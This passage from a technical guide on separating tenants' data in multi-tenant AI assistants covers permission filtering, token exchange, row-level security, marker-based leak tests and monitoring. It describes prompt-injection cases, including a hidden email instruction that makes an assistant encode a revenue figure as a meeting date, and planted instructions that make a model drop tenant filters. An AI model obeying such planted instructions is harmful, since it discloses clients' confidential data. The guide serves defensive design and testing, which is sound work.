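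Filtering after the search kept forbidden documents out but also lost permitted ones. The test's database, sqlite-vec, couldn't filter during the search, so the software fetched five times as many results as it needed and filtered those. It found 100% of the five best permitted results in a collection of 100 chunks, 10% in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. These figures are inversely proportional to the collection's size, so they probably reflect an unusually uniform artificial collection, but the general problem is the same as in the 2% example.

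Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search for production use, and they include pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, among them. But Zhong and colleagues used pgvector with row-level security as their example of filtering after the search, so a developer has to test the exact combination of database, index and permission rule.

The guarantee of zero leaks rests on assumptions that the experiment didn't test. The login service must assign each token to the right tenant, the ownership labels must be correct and unchangeable, and the database must apply its filters correctly. The experiment used a simple stand-in for authentication, so it couldn't reveal faults in a real login system. The guarantee also doesn't cover dishonest administrators, a compromised server, timing attacks or anything the model learned in training. The leak rates cover only leaks between tenants,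 but many companies also need to separate groups within one tenant.

### Tools that use the user's rights

Corvane's old ticket lookup used a service account that could read every client's tickets. The server could instead forward Dana's login token to the ticket service, which would give the lookup her rights. But if that token works for the whole application, a faulty or compromised ticket service could use it to do anything else Dana can do.

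*Token exchange*, part of the OAuth authorisation standards, avoids this. Corvane's server presents Dana's token and its own credentials to an authorisation service, which returns a new token that names Dana as the user and the assistant as the program acting for her. The new token works only with the ticket service, permits only reading and expires after a few minutes. As with credential brokering, the model never sees it.

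The ticket service then allows an action only if all three permit it:

allowed actions = Dana's rights ∩ the assistant's rights ∩ the token's scope

Suppose Dana can read and close Alder's tickets, the assistant can read and comment on any client's tickets, and the token permits only reading. The assistant can then read Alder's tickets and do nothing else. If Dana later loses access to a ticket, the assistant loses access too, provided the ticket service checks her current permissions.

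Some outside services accept only an application key. Corvane would then need a separate key for each client, if the service allows it, so that a mistake in Alder's session can't expose Birch's data. Scheduled jobs need a similar arrangement because no user is logged in when they run. A program that prepares Alder's weekly ticket summary should have its own identity, with access only to Alder's tickets.

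### Databases and generated queries

Many assistants let the model write database queries in SQL, the standard language for this purpose, so that users can ask questions the developers didn't foresee. Some developers tell the model to include a condition such as "client = Alder" in every query. The model will usually comply, but it can leave the condition out or put it in a way that doesn't work. Suppose Dana asks for failed and pending tickets, and the model writes the condition

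client = 'Alder' AND status = 'failed' OR status = 'pending'

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so this returns Alder's failed tickets and every client's pending ones. A query that combines several tables may need the condition on more than one of them. If Dana asks how Alder's failure rate compares with the average, the model may drop the condition because it needs other clients' data to answer. A planted instruction could also tell the model to leave it out. If the model omitted the condition just once in 1,000 queries, an assistant that ran 10,000 queries a day would leave it out ten times daily. (This rate is invented.)

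*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether a model writes SQL only when the user's role permits it. Each test case contains a question, a role and that role's access policy. Ordinary code checks whether the role may run the correct query. If it may, the expected output is that query, and otherwise it is a refusal. The policies cover tables, columns and operations but not rows, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still write a query that returns another tenant's rows from a table the role may use.

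With row-level security, the database adds the tenant condition itself. If the model queries for all pending tickets, the database returns only Alder's. A poor query can still lead to a wrong answer, but the model can't reach Birch's rows by leaving out the tenant condition.

Several details can undo this protection. In PostgreSQL, the owner of a table normally bypasses its row-level rules, so the assistant shouldn't connect as the owner. Applications also reuse database connections, so if the server records the tenant in a connection setting and doesn't reset it, the next request may run with the previous tenant's identity. SQL written by the model might also change that setting. It is safer to give each tenant a separate database login, or to accept only a restricted form of query that can't change settings.

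Companies with more complicated policies can use *attribute-based access control*, whose rules compare properties of the user and the data, such as department and classification. *ARACDE* (2026) describes how to connect an external engine for such rules to an existing database. In MySQL, this added about 0.06 milliseconds per query compared with ordinary database permissions, an increase of 2.8% to 5.5% for fast operations. Under heavier simultaneous use, it added 2 to 3 milliseconds. Both delays are tiny compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

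### Memory

The server should store Dana's memory under both her employer and her user ID, and load it only after checking her login. If it used her name or email address alone, two users with the same name might share a record, or a new employee given a former employee's address might inherit that person's memory.

A memory can also outlast the permission it depended on. Suppose the assistant reads a payroll file on Dana's behalf and saves a note about overtime costs. Dana then moves to another team and loses access to the file, but the note remains in the assistant's memory for her. Corvane can store the identifiers of the source documents with each note and, before loading the note, check that Dana may still read those documents.

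Shared memories need this check even more. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes a system for company data in which agents in several departments reuse stored results. When an agent queries the database, the system records which tables, columns and filters produced the result, and it checks this record before an agent in another department can reuse the result. For example, a sales agent might be allowed to see total revenue but not a stored figure calculated from individual salaries.

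The lookup normally took less than 2 microseconds, and about 14 microseconds when it had to reject all 50 stored candidates, so speed is not an obstacle. A record for a typical query takes 200 to 600 bytes, about four to eight times as much as the result alone. Keeping a complete record is harder when a model writes a free-text note from several documents and a conversation.

### Answers that several people will read

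Filtering by Dana's rights is enough when only Dana reads the answer. But an assistant may also draft her emails, answer in a group chat or edit a shared document. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argue that all content in such an interaction must be authorised for every participant. This applies the recipient check on outgoing replies before the model reads anything. If A(u) is the set of items that user u may read, the context for participants u₁, …, uₙ may contain only

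A(u₁) ∩ A(u₂) ∩ … ∩ A(uₙ)

They illustrate the danger with an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. It finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. The message looks harmless, so Alice sends it, and Bob learns the figure. Blocking links and images wouldn't prevent this, and neither would asking Alice to approve the text. Under the proposed rule, the revenue file never enters the context, because Bob isn't allowed to read it.

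The rule can also exclude material that the user needs. Suppose Dana wants to discuss a disputed surcharge with Marek, who runs Alder's computers, or with the firm's fuel supplier:

| Item | Dana may read | Marek may read | Supplier may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane's public manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's setup notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplier's invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Alder's contract with the supplier | Yes | No | No |
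| Alder's network plan | No | Yes | No |

The assistant can use four items when Dana works alone and two when she works with Marek. In a reply to the supplier, it can use only the manual, which doesn't mention surcharges. The supplier surely has its own copies of the contract and the invoices, but Alder's access-control lists don't show that.

Bhatt and colleagues allow for such cases. If Dana will review the draft, the assistant may ask for her explicit consent to use a document that the recipient can't read. If the assistant sends messages automatically, it must exclude the document. The request for consent should name the document, because Dana may not be able to tell from the draft what the model took from that document. By agreeing, she accepts that anything in the document might reach the supplier.

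Each additional reader can only shrink the set of documents the assistant can use. If each of five people could read a random 80% of the documents, only about 33% would be readable by all five. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, so the loss would normally be smaller. But in a document open to the whole company, the assistant could use only material that everyone there may read. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much the rule worsens answers, so it is hard to judge how often users would accept it.

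They apply the same principle to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, in this case on a company's documents. Only people with permission to read every training document may use the resulting model. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning includes the first version of this method. The principle would rule out training one shared model on all of Corvane's clients' tickets, because retrieval filters can't remove what the model has already learned.

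### What access scoping can't prevent

The checks enforce whatever permissions they are given, so they can't protect files that Alder has shared too widely. Wrong labels can also give people access they shouldn't have. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, the permission checks Thornton studied for graph searches remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Corvane can tell Alder which sensitive-looking files are open to everyone, but only Alder knows which of them should be.

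A user can also infer a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Suppose Dana may see the total monthly pay of a five-person team, but not individual salaries. The total is $21,400 in March and $17,150 in April, after one person has left and nothing else has changed, so the person who left earned $4,250 a month. Dana could work this out from two spreadsheets, but an assistant makes it easier because it can find both totals and subtract them in answer to one question. A rule that hides totals for fewer than four people wouldn't help, since the March total covers five people and the April total covers four.

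Finally, users can misuse the access they have. Dana is allowed to read Alder's price list for her work, so the assistant will summarise it for her even if she intends to take it to a competitor. A planted instruction can also make the assistant misuse her access without her knowledge, which is why Corvane also needs controls on outbound channels. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that a system with no unauthorised retrieval may still disclose too much to an authorised user.

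## Testing whether tenants are separated

Even if Corvane's design includes every permission check it needs, a developer can forget one in a new feature. Corvane can look for such faults by trying to read one client's data from another client's account.

### A marker test

Corvane can create two test clients, Cedar and Dogwood, on the same system as its real ones. It then gives Cedar some texts that each contain a *marker*, a harmless random string that occurs nowhere else. Patel (2026) recommends this method in *Testing Multi-Tenant AI Applications for Data Leakage* and uses markers with a short prefix followed by 24 random hexadecimal digits. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ such strings, so one of Cedar's can't appear in a Dogwood session by chance. Each store gets a different marker, so Corvane can tell which one leaked.

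| Store | What Corvane plants for Cedar | What a Dogwood user does |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A setup note with the marker as a project code | Asks about the subject of the note |
| Tickets | A ticket on a failed export, with the marker in a comment | Asks for tickets on failed exports |
| Memory | A Cedar user's request to remember the marker as a server name | Asks what the assistant remembers about the server |
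| Answer cache | A question from a Cedar user whose answer contains the marker | Asks the same question and some paraphrases before the stored answer expires |
| Traces | A Cedar session with its own marker in the user's message | Requests that session's trace by its identifier |

The tester then searches for the markers in Dogwood's answers, in the chunks and other items in its contexts, and in the logs of its requests, including the arguments of tool calls. Patel also recommends logging in as one client and changing any client name that the browser sends. If Dogwood's user receives Cedar's data this way, the server is relying on the client name from the browser without checking it against the login.

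The marker should be in a normal text on a subject that Dogwood has no documents about. The search would rarely return a note containing only a random string, because no ordinary question resembles it. A model may also paraphrase the text and leave the string out. Corvane could add the name of an invented bank to Cedar's setup note, since a paraphrase would probably keep it. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for protecting private examples in the context, uses three kinds of marker: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", and a run of 16 rare tokens.

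The test also needs a control, in which a Cedar user finds each marker. Patel's sample program skips requests that fail and reports a problem only when it finds a marker. If Dogwood's login had expired, the server would refuse every request and the program would report no leaks.

### Why the answer isn't enough

Thornton's tests of leaked contexts showed that a model can receive another client's text without repeating it. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) gave two very small models a context that included a forbidden tenant's record, with a marker and an instruction to disclose it. Without any defence, the marker was in the context in all 16 runs but in the answer in only three, so a tester who read only the answers would have passed the other 13 runs.

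In another set of 16 runs, the prompt labelled the record as untrusted data, and the marker appeared in nine answers. That increase may be due to chance. When code removed the marker before the model ran, no answers contained it.

Alpay and Alpay split the probability of a disclosure into two parts:

q · p + (1 − q) · δ

Here q is the probability that the forbidden text enters the context, p is the probability that the model then repeats it, and δ is the probability that the model invents the same text without having seen it. For a random marker, δ is practically zero. Corvane's code determines q, whereas p can change with the model or the wording of a question. Inspecting the chunks measures q directly, so it reveals a missing filter even if the current model rarely repeats the forbidden text.

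When several agents share a task, the tester also has to check the messages between them and their shared memory. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found private data that the task didn't require in the final answers of 27.2% of runs. Including messages between agents and shared memory raised the figure to 68.9%, so checking only the answers would have missed leaks in 41.7% of runs. The study used 2024 models and a strict standard that counted unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same company as a leak.

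### What a clean result proves

Suppose Corvane sends 300 independent probes from Dogwood's account and finds no marker anywhere. If the true leak rate is p, the probability of n clean probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, write that the approximation 3/n works for samples above 30. They wanted surgeons to remember it when reading of a complication rate of zero.

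For 300 probes the bound is about 1%. At 100,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 leaks daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. If the rate were 0.1%, Corvane would leak 100 times a day and still have a 74% chance of passing. To lower the bound to one leak a day, it would need 300,000 clean probes.

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) measured how much a limited test can miss. They trained invented secrets into models and tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt extracted the secret. A random selection of 256 prompts would have found nothing in about 41% of those cases. Where only one prompt worked, a tester would have needed to try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

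Choosing prompts that resembled earlier successes found 28% of the leaking prompts, while random selection found 6%. But it failed to find any leak about as often as random selection did, because it had no earlier success to work from until it found the first leaking prompt. These secrets were in the models' weights, so the percentages don't apply to Corvane's document search, but a fault there could also affect only a few unusual questions.

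### Faults outside the bound

The formula assumes that the probes are independent and resemble the requests the application will serve. Sending one question 300 times to software that always handles it the same way counts as only one probe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a leak test. Such a test can also miss three kinds of fault, no matter how many probes it sends.

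**Simultaneous requests.** If a fault swaps two replies only when requests from different clients arrive within five milliseconds of each other, a test that sends one request at a time would not detect it even after a million probes. If 100,000 requests arrived at random over a day, about 580 pairs would be that close together, many of them from different clients.

The official TypeScript software development kit for MCP had a fault that could send one client's response to another when several clients shared one server and connection object, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026). The fault affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) classifies it as a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of separate operations, and lists version 1.26.0 as the fix.

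**Stale permissions.** Cedar and Dogwood are new, and nobody has ever changed their users' rights, so the basic test can't detect a permission that still works after it has been removed. Corvane has to test this separately. It can let a Dogwood user read a marked file, remove that right, and have the user ask about the file immediately, again after the login token expires, and again after the next index update. This shows how long the old permission keeps working.

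A test for tenant separation covers only the parts of the application it probes. Suppose all 300 probes go through the chat window, but a separate feature that drafts replies for support staff handles 2% of requests and has no tenant filter. That feature could expose other clients' documents in up to 2,000 requests a day, and the chat test would still find no leaks.

### What reading the code can prove

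A reviewer can verify a tenant filter for every possible question because the filter doesn't depend on the question. Suppose all of Corvane's searches go through one function. The reviewer needs to confirm that the function always filters by the client named in the login token and refuses to search if no client is named. The reviewer also needs to confirm that no other code can reach the index, which is harder to establish by reading the code. Corvane can make this easier by giving the index's credentials only to the service that runs the function.

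A reviewer can't do the same for a model. Feng and Stiller prove that it is co-NP-complete, in general, to confirm that no prompt in a given set causes a leak, even with a full description of the model and no randomness in its output, so no known method is fast in every case. They identify some restricted designs that a program can check quickly, but their proofs concern idealised models, not commercial ones.

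Code review also has limits, because the reviewer relies on correct labels and on a database that applies the condition as documented. *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites a PostgreSQL flaw, CVE-2024-10976, that exposed rows which row-level security should have blocked, but it still recommends row-level security as protection against developers' mistakes. Corvane therefore needs both methods, because the review covers questions nobody has tried and the marker test can expose faults in the running system that the reviewer couldn't see.

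### Repeating the test

A clean result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Rebuilding the index can drop labels from chunks, a new connector may sign in with broader rights, and a changed prompt can lead the model to call a tool it rarely used before. Patel recommends running the tests automatically on every release and blocking the release if a marker leaks. Each run should use new markers, since old ones might still be in a cache or log.

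Patel's sample program looks for markers only in the server's replies, so Corvane would have to extend it to check the retrieved chunks. Corvane could also test the code directly, for example by confirming that a search without a client's name fails rather than returning results. This test takes one request and doesn't need a model.

For the simultaneous test, Corvane could simulate 50 users from each client, give each user a different marker, and have them all request their own markers at once. Each reply should contain that user's marker and no other user's. The program should also cancel some requests before the reply arrives, because cancelled requests triggered ChatGPT's 2023 mix-up. Running the test with only a few server processes makes different clients' requests more likely to share a connection.

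Load can also change what a model writes. Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in groups of eight and then one at a time. In 342 cases, a prompt leaked a secret in one run but not in the other. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run in the same order, every output was identical. A test on an idle system can therefore give the same results every time and still differ from results under heavy traffic.

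*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such rare outputs. The method measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest values to forecast that behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This could help Corvane estimate how often a model will repeat forbidden text, but not whether a cache will mix up two clients.

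### Monitoring live traffic

For every request, the server can compare the owner of each retrieved chunk with the user's employer. Dana may receive only chunks owned by Alder or by Corvane itself, so a single chunk from Birch should stop the request and raise an alarm. GenAI Systems Lab's *Context Bleed* suggests periodically searching as one tenant and raising an alarm if any result belongs to another. Checking every request takes little more work and also covers questions the operator wouldn't think to ask.

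This alarm fails if a chunk has the wrong label, because the filter and the alarm both rely on that label. Corvane can reduce that risk by regularly comparing a sample of labels with the original file store. The alarm also fails if the session has Dana listed as a Birch employee. GenAI Systems Lab also suggests keeping artificial users with unique strings in their data and logging any answer that shows one of these strings to someone else, which may help in both cases. Corvane could leave Cedar's markers in the live system and search for them in contexts as well as answers.

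GenAI Systems Lab also proposes scanning answers for other people's personal data. For a support assistant, this would cause many false alarms, because tickets legitimately contain colleagues' names and phone numbers.

Monitoring can also reveal someone looking for a gap in the separation between tenants. Requests that name another client, a series of guessed file identifiers or many refused lookups from one account are suspicious, even if every attempt fails. The server records these attempts exactly, whereas a classifier has to judge from the wording of a request whether someone is trying to extract the system prompt. A single mismatch may be a software bug, so Corvane should investigate before it blocks an account.

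### Finding out who saw what

If Corvane discovers a leak, it will have to tell each affected client what got out and who received it. A log of access decisions shows only part of this, because a stored answer or a faulty connector may have bypassed the check. Corvane needs these records for each request:

| Record | What Corvane can determine from it |
|---|---|
| Time, request identifier, and the user and client from the verified login | Who asked |
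| Identifier, version and owner of every chunk, ticket and memory in the context | What the model received, even if someone has since edited the document |
| For a stored answer, the request that first produced it | Whose data the answer was based on |
| The answer as sent, and the arguments of every tool call | What the user or an outside service received |
| Versions of the prompt, index, connectors and permission rules | When the fault began and ended |

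Suppose a release on Monday removed the tenant filter from the reply-drafting feature, and Corvane restored it on Wednesday. Corvane's records of who owns the documents in each context show that 40 requests included another client's documents. For nine of those requests, the stored answers or tool calls contain information from the other client's documents. Without the stored answers and tool calls, Corvane would have to treat all 40 requests as disclosures.

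The records have to identify the tenant reliably. Aitherium's *The Silent Data Leak in Multi-Tenant AI*, a software vendor's account of faults in its own product, describes traces stored under a session identifier alone. If two tenants' sessions had the same identifier, one tenant could have retrieved the other's tool results and intermediate model outputs. The traces Aitherium exported to monitoring programs also had no tenant identifier, so an investigator couldn't have sorted them by tenant.

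These logs are sensitive copies of the context. El Yagoubi and colleagues count logs among seven channels through which an agent system can leak, and *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) defines a separate leakage rate for shared logging systems. After a leak, Birch's log may contain Alder's data. Corvane would have to remove that data before giving Birch the log to help with an investigation, or it would disclose the data a second time.

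Corvane can limit the risk by storing identifiers for a long time and full answers only briefly, with stricter access to the answers. But if it deletes the answers too soon, it may not be able to tell what a user saw. Asana's fault lasted about five weeks before the company found it, so a 30-day limit would already have deleted the answers from the first few days.
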